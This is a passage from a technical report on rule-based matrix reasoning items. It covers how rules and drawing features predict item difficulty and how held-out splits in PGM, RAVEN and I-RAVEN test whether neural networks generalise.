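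Embretson's equation for discrimination gives a better reason to be careful with the drawing. Overlay had no measurable effect on difficulty, but it lowered discrimination by about 0.5 from a starting level of about 1.3. On an item with three concrete rules and no overlay, a person one unit above average has a 78 percent chance of success, and a person one unit below average has a 22 percent chance. With overlay, the chances are 68 and 32 percent, so the item is much less useful for distinguishing stronger reasoners from weaker ones.

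In these 90 items, the drawing did not vary independently of the rules. Diehl and Embretson therefore later crossed eight rule structures with eight ways of drawing them, making 64 items. The drawing again had an effect, but it was small compared with that of the rules.

### Preuß and Preckel's test

Preuß and Preckel (2025), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion about the drawing. They reanalysed answers to a test for very able people that Preckel published in 2003. She had built 189 items with 4×4 grids, covering all pairs of her rules, and tried them on university students. She then made the final 26 items by adding further rules to the 14 hardest. Each final item had nine options, including "no alternative correct".

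The 633 test-takers were aged 13 to 58 and came from German schools and clubs for the intellectually gifted. Most worked on paper and the rest online, with no time limit. Before starting, everyone received a booklet that explained all the rules and ways of drawing the figures, and they were encouraged to begin only when they understood them. The share of correct answers ranged from 27 percent on the hardest item to 84 percent on the easiest.

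Preuß and Preckel estimated the difficulty of nine components from the 18 items, out of 26, that fitted the Rasch model. A positive estimate means that a component is harder than average.

| Component | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The last cell contains everything from the cells before it | −0.366 |
| Addition with null element | The last cell keeps only the elements that occur once, or only those that occur more than once | −0.218 |
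| Completeness | Every row contains the same elements in a different order | −0.395 |
| Cutting quantities | The last cell keeps only what all the cells before it share | 0.407 |
| Successive sequences | A figure changes step by step, sometimes in growing steps | 0.187 |
| Drawing principles | Figures overlap or merge | 1.109 |
| Variation of open shapes | The item varies open and closed shapes | −0.135 |
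| Multiple relations | Several rules change the same figure | −0.314 |
| Direction of rule application | Rules run along rows, down columns or both | −0.101 |

Completeness is the distribution-of-three rule with four values, and cutting quantities is an AND over three cells.

We can use the table to compare two items that each have two rules. The first combines addition and completeness, so its difficulty is −0.366 − 0.395 = −0.761. The second combines cutting quantities and successive sequences and has overlapping figures, so its difficulty is 0.407 + 0.187 + 1.109 = 1.703. With the constant c set to zero, the Rasch formula gives a person of average ability (θ = 0) a 68 percent chance of solving the first item and a 15 percent chance of solving the second. Without the overlap, the second item's difficulty would be 0.594 and the chance of solving it 36 percent, so the choice of rules accounts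 for somewhat more of the gap than the overlap does.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Preuß and Preckel centred the values before printing them, shifting all nine by the same amount to bring the average close to zero. The shift matters because the items have different numbers of components. If the original values were all 0.3 higher, for example, the first item would gain 0.6 and the second 0.9, and the chances would be 54 and 7 percent. Centring also explains why so many values are negative. An addition rule is easier than the average component, but adding one to an item doesn't necessarily make it easier.

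The large value for drawing principles needs more caution than the others. One of Preuß and Preckel's three models ranked drawing principles as the easiest of the nine components, although they write that overlapping and merged figures contributed the most to difficulty in every model. The value also conflicts with Embretson's finding that fusion makes items easier and overlay has no effect on difficulty.

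The booklet may explain part of the disagreement. People who already know every possible rule have less to discover, so more of the difficulty could come from making out the figures. Preckel's participants were also exceptionally able, and they may struggle with different components than most people do. Neither explanation has been tested on these items, so a designer shouldn't assume that overlapping figures make an item harder by a fixed amount.

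### Do difficulties add or multiply?

Preuß and Preckel mainly wanted to test an idea implicit in Carpenter and colleagues' account. If a solver has to find every rule and keep all of them in mind, failing at any step means failing the item, so the chance of solving the item should be the product of the chances of handling each component. Someone who handles one component 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent of the time would solve an item that combines them 48 percent of the time. Someone who can never handle the second component would never solve the item, no matter how easy the rest is.

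In the LLTM, no single component can rule out a correct answer, because the difficulties of the components add up and a person with enough ability can make up for any of them. Preuß and Preckel compared the LLTM with the *least squares distance method*, which multiplies the chances of getting each component right. They checked how closely the difficulties from each model matched those that the Rasch model had estimated item by item. They fitted all the models to the answers given on paper and used the online answers as a further check.

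| Model | Correlation, paper | Correlation, online |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (LLTM) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Multiplicative | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Multiplicative, with item discrimination | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The additive model did better in both groups. Removing two items that fitted the multiplicative model especially badly didn't change this. Without them, the correlations for the test on paper rose to 0.98 for the additive model and 0.85 for the multiplicative one. Preuß and Preckel also predicted difficulty with an ordinary regression on four components, which explained 66.3 percent of the variation. Adding terms for possible interactions between rules and drawing raised this only to 66.6 percent.

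Preuß and Preckel considered three explanations. The first is that the multiplicative method is unstable, since its two versions gave almost unrelated orderings of component difficulty (rank correlation 0.01). The second is that people who missed a rule could still find the answer by comparing the options. They think this unlikely because, they say, Preckel designed the wrong options to prevent it. They favour the third explanation, that the drawing and the rules put separate demands on the solver that add up.

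But they list several reasons for doubt. The items did not cover every combination of rules and ways of drawing, so the values of single components are hard to separate. The eight excluded items might have behaved differently, and excluding them because they didn't fit the Rasch model may have favoured the LLTM, which extends that model. The online group was highly self-selected, since only around 8 percent of the roughly 3,000 people who opened the link took part. And the explanatory booklet may have removed much of the work of finding rules, which is half of what the theory is about.

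The test of interactions also had little power, because a regression with 18 items and eight predictors could have detected only a very strong interaction. The results count against a strictly multiplicative rule, at least for gifted people who know the rules in advance, but they don't exclude interactions between components.

### How much of the difficulty do the features explain?

A correlation of 0.91 means that the components account for 83 percent of the variation in difficulty between items. This doesn't show that a designer can skip trying out new items, because nine components have a lot of freedom to fit 18 items. In an ordinary regression, nine meaningless features, such as random numbers, would on average explain 9/17, or 53 percent, of the variation by chance. In general, the average share explained by chance is the number of features divided by one less than the number of items.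 A standard correction, the *adjusted* share, takes this into account.

The table shows both calculations for Preuß and Preckel's study and for the IMak study, which fitted the LLTM twice, once with five broad rules and once with nine more specific ones. The last two columns are approximate because the LLTM is not an ordinary regression.

| Study | Items | Features | Share explained | Expected by chance | Adjusted share |
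|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preuß and Preckel | 18 | 9 | 83% | 53% | 64% |
| IMak, five rules | 23 | 5 | 46% | 23% | 30% |
| IMak, nine rules | 23 | 9 | 55% | 41% | 24% |

By this estimate, the nine specific rules in the IMak study predict difficulty no better than the five broad ones. Preuß and Preckel's components still explain well over half of the variation, but much less than 83 percent.

The correlation of 0.89 shows that the items hard for one group were also hard for the other. But the online group solved the same 18 items, so its results don't show whether the component values predict the difficulty of items that weren't used to estimate them, which a designer needs to know. Researchers could test this by setting aside a few items, estimating the values from the rest, and comparing the predictions with how people did on the items set aside.

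The three design choices in Hornke and Habon's 1986 procedure explained about 40 percent of the differences in difficulty across a bank of 648 items. With so many items, almost none of this share can be due to chance, so it may be a better guide to what simple design features can predict than the 83 percent from 18 items.

The difficulty values of single rules can also change between studies. IMak's items show a main shape with a small trapezium and a dot, and each of the three can move. The researchers compared the rules' values with those from an earlier study, in which 422 students solved similar items on paper.

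| Rule | Earlier study | IMak study |
|---|---|---|
| Main shape turns clockwise, short turn | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Main shape turns counterclockwise, short turn | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| Reflection | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Trapezium turns clockwise, short turn | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| Trapezium turns counterclockwise, short turn | 1.40 | −0.26 |
| Trapezium turns clockwise, long turn | 1.61 | 0.11 |

Most rules were about as hard as before, but turning the trapezium went from one of the hardest rules to making almost no difference. In an otherwise average item, a rule with a difficulty of 1.40 would give an average person a 20 percent chance of answering correctly, and a rule with a difficulty of −0.26 would give a 56 percent chance. IMak draws one more line inside the main shape than the earlier items had, which may have helped people keep track of its orientation. The move from paper to the internet may also have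 made a difference. The researchers found neither explanation convincing, since both changes should have affected the other rules too.

### Clones and variants

Designers call a feature that affects difficulty a *radical* and one that only changes an item's surface an *incidental*. Changing only an item's incidentals produces *clones*, which should be as hard as the original. Changing its radicals produces *variants*, which are meant to differ in difficulty. In the example at the start of this report, replacing the circles, squares and triangles with stars, crosses and hexagons would produce a clone, while adding a rule for colour would produce a variant.

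Clones let a tester give people different items of the same difficulty, so an adaptive test can choose a family of clones at the right difficulty and then draw one at random, as Loe describes. Variants fill out the range from easy to hard, and they look less alike than clones, which helps with test security.

A program can produce an almost unlimited number of clones. In IMak, the user sets the rules and asks for any number of clones, also called *isomorphs*. The program varies how the first figure looks, and after 768 items it warns that the starting positions may repeat.

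Data are needed to establish whether these items are equally hard, because a feature the designer considers incidental may turn out to be a radical. The extra line in IMak's main shape is a possible example. Replacing triangles with circles in an item with a rotation rule would also make the rotation invisible.

Embretson compared four ways of describing 90 items, made up of three clones from each of 30 structures. She compared them on a scale where 0 means treating all 90 items as the same and 1 means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination separately.

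| What the model knows about an item | Score |
|---|---|
| Its features, with equal discrimination for all items (LLTM) | 0.71 |
| Its features, with discrimination also depending on them | 0.74 |
| Which of the 30 structures it comes from | 0.94 |
| Its own difficulty and discrimination | 1.00 |

An item's structure predicted its difficulty nearly as well as the item's identity did, and clearly better than the number of rules, their abstractness and the three drawing features together. So the structures affected difficulty in some way that these five features didn't capture.

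This suggests a way to build a large item bank with fewer resources than predicting every item's difficulty from its rules would take. A developer can try out a few items from each structure, estimate the structure's difficulty, and generate clones from it. The developer relies on predictions from single features only for new structures, where those predictions are weakest.

Even good clones differ a little in difficulty. *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation* (Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden, 2011) therefore uses a *hierarchical* model, which groups items into families. Each family comes from one combination of design rules, and its members are supposed to differ only on the surface. The model can estimate a typical difficulty for each family and how much its members vary around it. If they vary a lot, the designer has missed a radical.

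### Why an "easy" or "hard" label needs checking

Generators often label items "easy", "medium" or "hard" according to the number of rules. Blum, Lozzia and colleagues (2015), in *Modelización de ítems de matrices figurales y pautas específicas propuestas*, show how such labels can be wrong. They wrote 36 items with 2×2 grids, using one, two or three rules, and expected each extra rule to make an item harder. They gave the items to 475 psychology students in Buenos Aires.

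Items with two rules were harder than items with one, with average difficulties of 0.11 and −0.48. Items with three rules averaged 0.16, but the difference from two rules could easily have been chance (p = 0.84). The researchers found that many three-rule items could be solved with just two of the rules, because every wrong option broke at least one of those two.

Before the next round, the developers cut one rule from each three-rule item. They then gave the revised test to 1,129 students, most of them in architecture and design, and two-rule items were again harder than one-rule items. The list of answer options had cancelled the effect of an added rule, which the developers learned only from people's answers. The hard matrices in TACIT may have a similar fault, because their three rules can change together and form a single pattern.

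People's answers did support the labels for the matrices from Sandia National Laboratories. *Recreating Raven's*, by Matzen, Benz and Dixon, describes how the software combines changes in shape, shading, orientation, size and number, and reports a study that compared 840 of its items with Raven's standard test. Sandia's online collection, *Matrices*, includes the items from that study and the complete data, so other researchers can look up how people did on an item instead of relying on its rules to predict its difficulty. The software no longer runs without editing.

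Millisecond, a company that sells software for psychology experiments, later used 12 Sandia items at four levels of difficulty in its *Abstract Matrix Reasoning* test. It cites the earlier study as evidence that the items cover the range of Raven's standard test. Millisecond also provides five versions of the test and says that they should in theory be about equally hard, but that nobody has confirmed this. A researcher who gave one version before a training course and another after it couldn't tell whether higher scores reflected improvement or an easier version.

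The way an item is drawn can also make its difficulty label inaccurate. Pahor and colleagues, who built a University of California test largely from Sandia's matrices, found that overlapping figures were hard to make out and some details were very small. Such an item could be hard for someone with a small screen or poor eyesight, regardless of its rules. By Embretson's estimates, this kind of difficulty also makes an item worse at distinguishing strong reasoners from weak ones.

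To check difficulty labels, a developer can give a sample of the generated items to people like the intended test takers, estimate each item's difficulty with the Rasch model, and compare it with the prediction. Items whose estimated difficulty is far from the prediction deserve a closer look. If an item is much easier than predicted, the options may reveal the answer, or two rules may change together. If it is much harder, a second rule may fit the grid, or the figures may be hard to see. The IMak researchers ask that nobody use new items from their package in practice without first checking that they meet the usual standards for tests.

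According to Embretson, several studies found that using predicted instead of measured difficulties makes ability scores only modestly less precise, and that giving each person a few more items makes up for the loss. This works when the prediction errors are independent, because items that are harder than predicted then tend to balance items that are easier. It fails when the predictions are wrong for a whole rule. If a developer had used the earlier values for IMak's trapezium, every item in which the trapezium turned would have been easier than predicted, and adding more of these items would not have helped.

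The check also has to match the test-takers. Preuß and Preckel's values come from gifted people who had studied the rules, so they are a poor basis for labelling items for schoolchildren seeing a matrix for the first time. They are even less suitable for a neural network, which may find quite different items hard.

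## Holding out rules to test generalisation

Researchers usually train a neural network on one set of generated items and test it on another. The easiest way to get both sets is to generate one large pool and divide it at random. No test item then appears in training, but both sets use the same rules, shapes and values, so a high score may show only that the network can solve new items of the kind it was trained on.

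### Why a random split tests little

In PGM's *neutral* split, Barrett and colleagues used different pictures for training and testing, but both sets use all 29 triples, the combinations of relation, object and attribute that serve as PGM's rules.

Items have 1.37 triples on average and a minimum of one. Items with three or four triples exceed that minimum by at least two, so they make up at most 0.37 / 2 = 18.5 percent of the total. The rest, at least 978,000 of the 1.2 million training items, have one or two triples. There are only 429 workable ways to choose these (29 single triples and 400 pairs), so each combination appears in more than 2,000 training items on average. A typical test item therefore shares its rules with thousands of training items and differs from them only in its values.

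In *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, a survey of networks for matrix puzzles, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022) conclude that PGM's neutral split measures whether a network has learned what a matrix puzzle is, not whether it can generalise. One network in their survey scored 98.0 percent on the neutral split but 14.9 percent when the test used darker colours and larger sizes than the training set, where guessing gives 12.5 percent. Of the 32 methods they compared on PGM, 15 had results only for the neutral split.

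A generator makes a stricter test possible because it records the rules of every item. The designer can create a *held-out split* by removing one rule, value or combination from the training set and putting it in every test item. If a network does well on new items with familiar rules but badly on the held-out items, the designer knows where the network failed to generalise.

### PGM's eight regimes

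Barrett and colleagues released PGM in eight versions, called *regimes*, each with its own training, validation and test items. The validation items follow the same pattern as the training items, and the test items contain whatever the regime withholds from training.

The scores below are percentages for the Wild Relation Network (WReN), the paper's best network, which compares the cells of the grid in pairs.

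| Regime | What appears only in the test | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | New pictures | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Interpolation | Every second value of colour and size | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 40 of the 400 workable pairs of triples | 63.9 | 41.9 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 4 of the 20 workable pairs of attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Held-out triples | 7 of the 29 triples | 63.4 | 19.0 |
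| Extrapolation | The upper half of the colour and size values | 69.3 | 17.2 |
| Held-out line type | Any rule on the type of lines | 59.5 | 14.4 |
| Held-out shape colour | Any rule on the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 |

The triple-pairs regime withholds pairs of specific rules, and the attribute-pairs regime withholds pairs of attributes. Suppose a test item has a progression in shape size and an XOR on line colour. In the triple-pairs regime, the training set never combines these two rules, but it may combine a progression in shape size with an OR on line colour. In the attribute-pairs regime, the training set never combines any rule on shape size with any rule on line colour. Each of these attributes allows five relations, so withholding this one pair of attributes removes 25 pairs of triples.

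The seven held-out triples include one for each attribute, counting shape colour and line colour separately. A network might learn XOR from positions and learn progressions from shape colour, then be tested on XOR applied to shape colour for the first time.

Barrett and colleagues conclude from these results that WReN learned to combine familiar triples rather than memorising each combination. It was much worse at working out an unfamiliar triple from its parts, and it could not apply a familiar relation to an attribute that had never carried a rule. They think a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes.

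The context-blind test supports this reading. A network that saw only the answer options scored 14.4 percent on held-out line type and 12.5 percent on held-out shape colour, the same as WReN, so seeing the grid gave WReN no measurable advantage in these two regimes.

Training may even have taught WReN to ignore these attributes. In the shape-colour regime, the colour of shapes in the training items is either fixed or noise. Over 1.2 million items, the network could learn that changes in shape colour never matter, but every test item depends on them. A score at chance level could therefore result from learning to ignore shape colour as much as from an inability to transfer a rule. A designer could check this by keeping shape colour fixed throughout training, so that there are no changes to ignore.

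*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) ranks splits by which values and combinations of values training leaves out. In the easiest kind, training covers every value and every combination. In the middle kind, it covers every value but not every combination, and in the hardest kind, test items have values absent from training. Judged by colour and size alone, PGM's interpolation and extrapolation regimes both belong to the hardest kind, yet WReN scored 64.4 percent on interpolation and 17.2 percent on extrapolation. A grey between two familiar greys is evidently much easier than a grey darker than all those seen in training.

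### Why the scores can't be ranked

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across regimes, because the test sets may differ in difficulty for reasons other than the generalisation they require. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking of what networks find hardest. For example, the test score for interpolation is higher than the neutral one, although every test item has unfamiliar values. Colour and size have only half as many values in this regime, which makes the items simpler.

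Items in the two pair regimes always have at least two triples, while most neutral items probably have one. In the attribute-pairs regime, WReN scored only 46.7 percent on validation items, which contain no held-out pairs. Much of the gap between its test score of 27.2 percent and its 62.6 percent in the neutral regime is therefore unrelated to generalisation.

Subtracting the test score from the validation score helps, and Barrett and colleagues order the regimes this way. The difference is 14.6 points for interpolation, about 20 for the two pair regimes and 44 to 52 for the rest. But it still compares two sets of items that may not be equally hard, and it can't grow once the test score has reached chance level unless the validation score rises.

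A cleaner design would train two networks of the same kind, one with the withheld rule and one without it, and test both on the same items. Any difference in their scores would then come from whether they had trained on that rule.

### Training a network to name the rules

Barrett and colleagues also tried to improve generalisation by training the network to predict an explanation along with each answer. The explanation was a string of 12 yes-or-no labels: two for the objects (shape, line), five for the attributes and five for the relations. An item with a progression in shape colour and another in shape number has "yes" for shape, colour, number and progression, and "no" for everything else. During training, the error on these labels counted ten times as much as the error on the answer.

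The labels don't record which relation governs which attribute. An item with a progression in shape colour and an XOR on shape type has the same string as an item with an XOR on shape colour and a progression in shape type. A network can therefore name every part correctly without knowing how the parts are paired.

Even so, the extra task helped in some regimes. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) compared seven later networks, and the last column gives the highest score among them in each regime. All scores are test scores in percent.

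| Regime | WReN | WReN, naming the rules | Best of seven later networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6 | 76.9 | 99.1 |
| Interpolation | 64.4 | 67.4 | 91.6 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9 | 56.3 | 97.7 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2 | 51.7 | 93.7 |
| Held-out triples | 19.0 | 20.1 | 48.8 |
| Extrapolation | 17.2 | 15.5 | 39.3 |
| Held-out line type | 14.4 | 16.4 | 30.1 |
| Held-out shape colour | 12.5 | 13.0 | 16.9 |

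Training WReN to name the rules improved its scores most on tests that recombined familiar triples. It made almost no difference on new triples or new attributes, and extrapolation got slightly worse. Yet in the extrapolation regime, the score on validation items, which used familiar values, rose from 69.3 to 93.6 percent. A researcher who looked only at those items would have missed that none of the improvement carried over to darker colours and larger sizes.

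WReN answered 87.4 percent of items correctly when it predicted all the labels correctly and 34.8 percent when it didn't. This does not show that predicting the labels caused the correct answers, since some items make both tasks easier.

By 2025, networks had nearly solved the two pair regimes, so WReN's low scores there reflected the limits of its own design. Every network still scored close to chance on rules about shape colour. The best scores in the last column come from four different networks, and the best average for a single network across the eight regimes was 58.3 percent.

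### Moving between RAVEN's layouts

RAVEN has no regimes like PGM's, but its seven layouts allow a different test of generalisation. Zhang and colleagues trained their best network on one layout and tested it on others with the same rules. The network combined a standard image-recognition model with a module that follows the structure of the picture.

| Training layout | Same layout | Other layouts |
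|---|---|---|
| One figure in the centre | 51.9% | Left and right 40.0%, up and down 35.5%, one inside another 38.8% |
| Left and right | 41.1% | Up and down 38.1% |
| Up and down | 43.6% | Left and right 39.5% |
| 2×2 grid | 40.9% | 3×3 grid 38.7% |
| 3×3 grid | 43.7% | 2×2 grid 39.1% |

The network lost only two to five points when it moved between similar layouts, but 12 to 16 when it moved from one figure to two. Zhang and colleagues read this as a weak but real ability to combine what it had learned. The network also did better when it trained on all seven layouts together, reaching 58.1 percent on the central figure, which they credit to the variety of the data. But the full training set has 42,000 items, compared with 6,000 for a single layout, so the network may have benefited from more examples instead.

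A more serious problem is that these experiments used RAVEN's original answer options, where a majority vote finds the answer. This method works equally well in every layout, so a network that had learned it would transfer well from the left-right layout to the up-down layout without learning any of the rules.

The same flaw makes RAVEN's result on naming the rules hard to interpret. The extra task made no difference to WReN and cut the best network's score from 59.6 to 20.7 percent, whereas it raised scores on PGM. The task may have made the network rely less on a shortcut, but the experiment can't show this.

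*Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning* (2021) shows how much the options can matter in a held-out test. It withholds rules from RAVEN-style items with a 3×3 grid in three ways:

- Training includes only some versions of each type of rule, and the test has the remaining versions.
- Training has only constant and progression rules, and the test has only arithmetic.
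- Training has only arithmetic, and the test has only constant and progression rules.

CoPINet, a network that compares the options with each other, averaged 59.8 percent across the three tests with the original style of options and 26.4 percent with the balanced options of I-RAVEN. The types of rules to generalise were the same in both cases, so its score fell by more than half because the shortcut was gone. With balanced options, all eight purely neural networks scored between 13 and 32 percent, while the paper's own system, which works out the rule by solving equations, scored about 65 percent.

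### Leaving rules out of I-RAVEN

In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) trained three networks on I-RAVEN items with some rules left out. One training set had no items with a progression, and a second had none with a progression or arithmetic. Li tested each network on both the rules it had trained on and the omitted ones. Two of the networks, CoPINet and the Dual-Contrast Network, took images as input. Li trained the third, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), from scratch on numerical descriptions of the figures.

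| Network | One rule omitted: trained rules | One rule omitted: omitted rule | Two rules omitted: trained rules | Two rules omitted: omitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| CoPINet | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| Dual-Contrast Network | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |

All three networks did far worse on omitted rules. The transformer's 47.0 percent is well above the chance rate of 12.5 percent, but it doesn't show that the network partly understood progressions. A solver who knows nothing about them could do as well on I-RAVEN by using familiar rules to eliminate options. Working out two attributes this way and guessing the third succeeds half the time, and working out only one succeeds a quarter of the time, not far below the 31.5 percent in the table.

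Li writes that the test items contain only the omitted rule, which could mean that every attribute follows it or that at least one does. The guessing explanation fits only if Li meant the second.

### What the token scores hide

Li also reports the percentage of the answer's symbols, or *tokens*, that the transformer got right. For items with one figure in the centre and progressions omitted, it got 96.9 percent of tokens right but chose the correct option only 45.3 percent of the time. Li explains that the options often differ by just one or two tokens, so a single mistake can lead to the wrong option.

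Only 3.1 percent of the tokens were wrong, but 54.7 percent of the answers were. If every wrong answer contains at least one wrong token, an answer must have at least 18 tokens. Li's example describes a figure with eight numbers, four for its position and one each for type, size, shade and angle. Brackets and commas bring this to 17 symbols, so the score probably counts punctuation, and perhaps an end-of-answer marker.

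Most of these symbols are the same in every answer, because the commas never change and a central figure is always in the same place. Only type, size and shade follow rules. A network that got one of these three wrong every time could get 16 of 17 symbols right, or 94 percent, and never solve an item. Scoring each attribute would be far more useful than scoring each token.

The token score can also understate a model's ability. On familiar rules in the 2×2 grid, the transformer got 80.8 percent of tokens right and chose the right option 82.5 percent of the time. RAVEN's noise attributes could explain the lower token score, since no solver can work out their values.

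### Were the conditions equally hard?

Omitting a second rule raised the two picture-based networks' scores by 14 and 21 points on the rules they had trained on. Li suggests that the remaining items were simpler. Without progressions and arithmetic, only constant and distribution of three are left, so a network has fewer rules to tell apart.

For CoPINet, the gap between trained and omitted rules grew from 28 to 57 points. Half of the increase came from its higher score on the trained rules, so the wider gap overstates how much worse it became at generalising. The items with omitted rules also changed, because the second test adds arithmetic. Isolating the effect of the smaller training set would require testing both versions of each network on the same progression items.

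The description of the data also doesn't give the sizes of the training sets. Suppose a program deleted every RAVEN item with an omitted rule, and the four kinds of rule were equally common. A single-part item has four rules, so 32 percent of such items (0.75⁴) would remain with one kind omitted and 6 percent (0.5⁴) with two. A two-part item has eight rules, so only 0.4 percent (0.5⁸) would remain with two kinds omitted, or about 23 of the 6,000 training items in a layout. The transformer solved every two-part item with familiar rules in three of the four layouts, which is hard to believe after so few examples. Li may have generated new items to fill the sets.

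### Is the missing rule really new?

A split can also hold out a rule by name but leave an equivalent rule in the training set. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) addresses this problem for tasks that apply several operations to a sequence of symbols. It runs each pair of tasks on 1,000 inputs and treats them as equivalent if their outputs match at least 1 percent of the time. Its strictest splits never put equivalent tasks in both the training and test sets.

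A similar check on matrix items would compare whole grids, because the complete rows usually rule out the wrong relation. However, a grid fits both progression and distribution of three when the progression starts from the same value in all three rows.

How often this happens depends on how many values an attribute has. Shape type in I-RAVEN has five, so a progression with a step of 2 has to use the first, third and fifth, and every row is identical. A step of 1 allows three possible rows, and all three rows of the grid match in one case out of nine. If both steps are equally common and each row's starting value is random, the rows match in 56 percent of progressions in type, 16 percent in size (six values) and 2 percent in shade (ten values).

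All three are above the 1 percent threshold. A network that never trained on progressions could therefore solve many type progressions, either by completing a set or by copying the cell above the gap. Some of the transformer's success on the "omitted" rule may have come from such items. A designer can prevent this by running every trained rule on each test grid and discarding the items where any of them gives the stored answer.

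### Models with unknown training data

Held-out splits work for these networks because they learn about matrices only from the training items, which the designer controls. A general model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns from an enormous collection of text and images that its developer usually doesn't publish. That collection may include PGM and RAVEN, which have been public for years, and the many other matrices in puzzle books and on websites. The designer can't withhold XOR from a model that may have already seen it thousands of times, and can't assume that PGM's seven held-out triples are new to it.

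Evidence that this matters comes from ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers how one coloured grid turns into another. People wrote its tasks by hand, and official scores come from tasks that stay private. But the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that private tasks offer little protection if they closely resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model generate huge numbers of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results.

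The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC. It tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of numbers with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised scores. The model's use of the colour code is strong evidence that it had been exposed to ARC, but it isn't evidence about matrix reasoning tests.

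Still, generated matrix items are more vulnerable to this problem than ARC's handmade ones. Anyone with RAVEN's code can produce as many training items as they like, and the same program generates any new test set in exactly the same way. Keeping the test items secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from training on every rule.

The foundation advises designers to make private tests differ in kind from anything public. For matrices, this means using rules that no public generator offers. The foundation's check for new puzzles could help find such rules. Under this check, two puzzles are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50 percent shorter than the combined length of two separate programs. XOR and distribution of two would fail because the same program solves both.

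A researcher can also fine-tune a general model on items that leave out one rule, then test it on items that use that rule. The model needs the same test before fine-tuning, because if it could already solve those items, a high score afterwards is no evidence that it generalised from the training items.

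## Reading results subtype by subtype

Researchers can also use a generator's records to score each kind of item separately, without withholding any rules. In 2018, WReN, the best network that Barrett and colleagues built for PGM, solved 62.6 percent of the items in the neutral split. It solved 80.1 percent of the items whose only rule governed the number of shapes, but 26.4 percent of those whose only rule governed their size.

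Later networks have surpassed WReN's scores on this split, reaching 99 percent. WReN's scores are still useful for learning to read a breakdown, because Barrett and colleagues published them by relation, attribute, object and number of rules, next to the scores of a network that saw only the answer options.

### What makes up the 62.6 percent

| Rules in the item | WReN | Options only |
|---|---|---|
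| 1 | 68.5% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 51.1% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 22.1% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 23.5% |
| All items | 62.6% | 22.8% |

The overall score depends on how many items of each kind the test contains. PGM's items have 1.37 rules on average, and the four scores average 62.6 percent only if about two thirds of the items have a single rule. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the same network would have scored 53.1 percent.

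Items with three rules were harder than items with four. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a fourth rule makes the item more complex but also provides more evidence for the answer. A solver who finds only one or two of the rules can use them to eliminate options, and four rules give more chances to find an easy one.

People usually do worse with each added rule. Koch and colleagues report that the number of rules was the strongest known predictor of difficulty (a correlation of −0.49) in an earlier test where people construct the missing figure. That test has no options to eliminate, so an extra rule only adds work. If the explanation for WReN is right, four-rule items should lose their advantage when a network has to produce the answer instead of choosing it.

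### Relation, attribute or options?

The next table covers only items with a single rule. The last column estimates the share of them, k, that WReN solved by using the grid. The estimate assumes that WReN did as well on the rest as the options-only network, which scored b. WReN's score is then s = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (s − b) / (1 − b).

| Single rule | WReN | Options only | Solved from the grid (estimate) |
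|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 64.7% | 30.1% | 49% |
| AND | 63.2% | 17.2% | 56% |
| Consistent union | 60.1% | 28.0% | 45% |
| Progression | 55.4% | 15.7% | 47% |
| XOR | 53.2% | 20.2% | 41% |
| Number | 80.1% | 18.1% | 76% |
| Position | 77.3% | 27.5% | 69% |
| Type | 61.0% | 28.1% | 46% |
| Colour | 58.9% | 18.7% | 49% |
| Size | 26.4% | 16.3% | 12% |
| Any rule on lines | 78.3% | 27.5% | 70% |
| Any rule on shapes | 46.2% | 18.6% | 34% |

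**OR and XOR.** WReN did 11.5 points better on OR than on XOR. The attributes are an unlikely cause, because PGM allows OR, AND and XOR on exactly the same six combinations of object and attribute. The answer options are a more likely cause, since the network that never saw a grid also did 9.9 points better on OR. In the last column's estimate, the gap shrinks to 8 points and AND is ahead of OR. But WReN scores each option separately, so it may have gained less from the options than the other network did. If it gained nothing and guessed when it failed, the same formula with b = 12.5 percent widens the gap to 13 points. Either way, some of the gap probably reflects the relation itself. Many of the median students in Carpenter and colleagues' study also struggled with distribution of two, which is equivalent to XOR.

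Progression's low score is harder to interpret. The rule never applies to positions or line types, so the score may partly come from the attributes it does apply to.

The gap between number and size is 54 points. Differences between the relations can't explain it, because their scores differ by at most 11.5 points. Size and colour also allow the same five relations, yet colour scored 32.5 points higher. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the network had trouble distinguishing small differences in size, while an extra shape is easy to notice.

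The picture dimensions support this. Each cell is 80 pixels wide, and neighbouring shape positions are a quarter of a cell, or 20 pixels, apart. If the shapes don't overlap, the largest is about 20 pixels wide, and with ten evenly spaced sizes, each is only about 2 pixels wider than the last.

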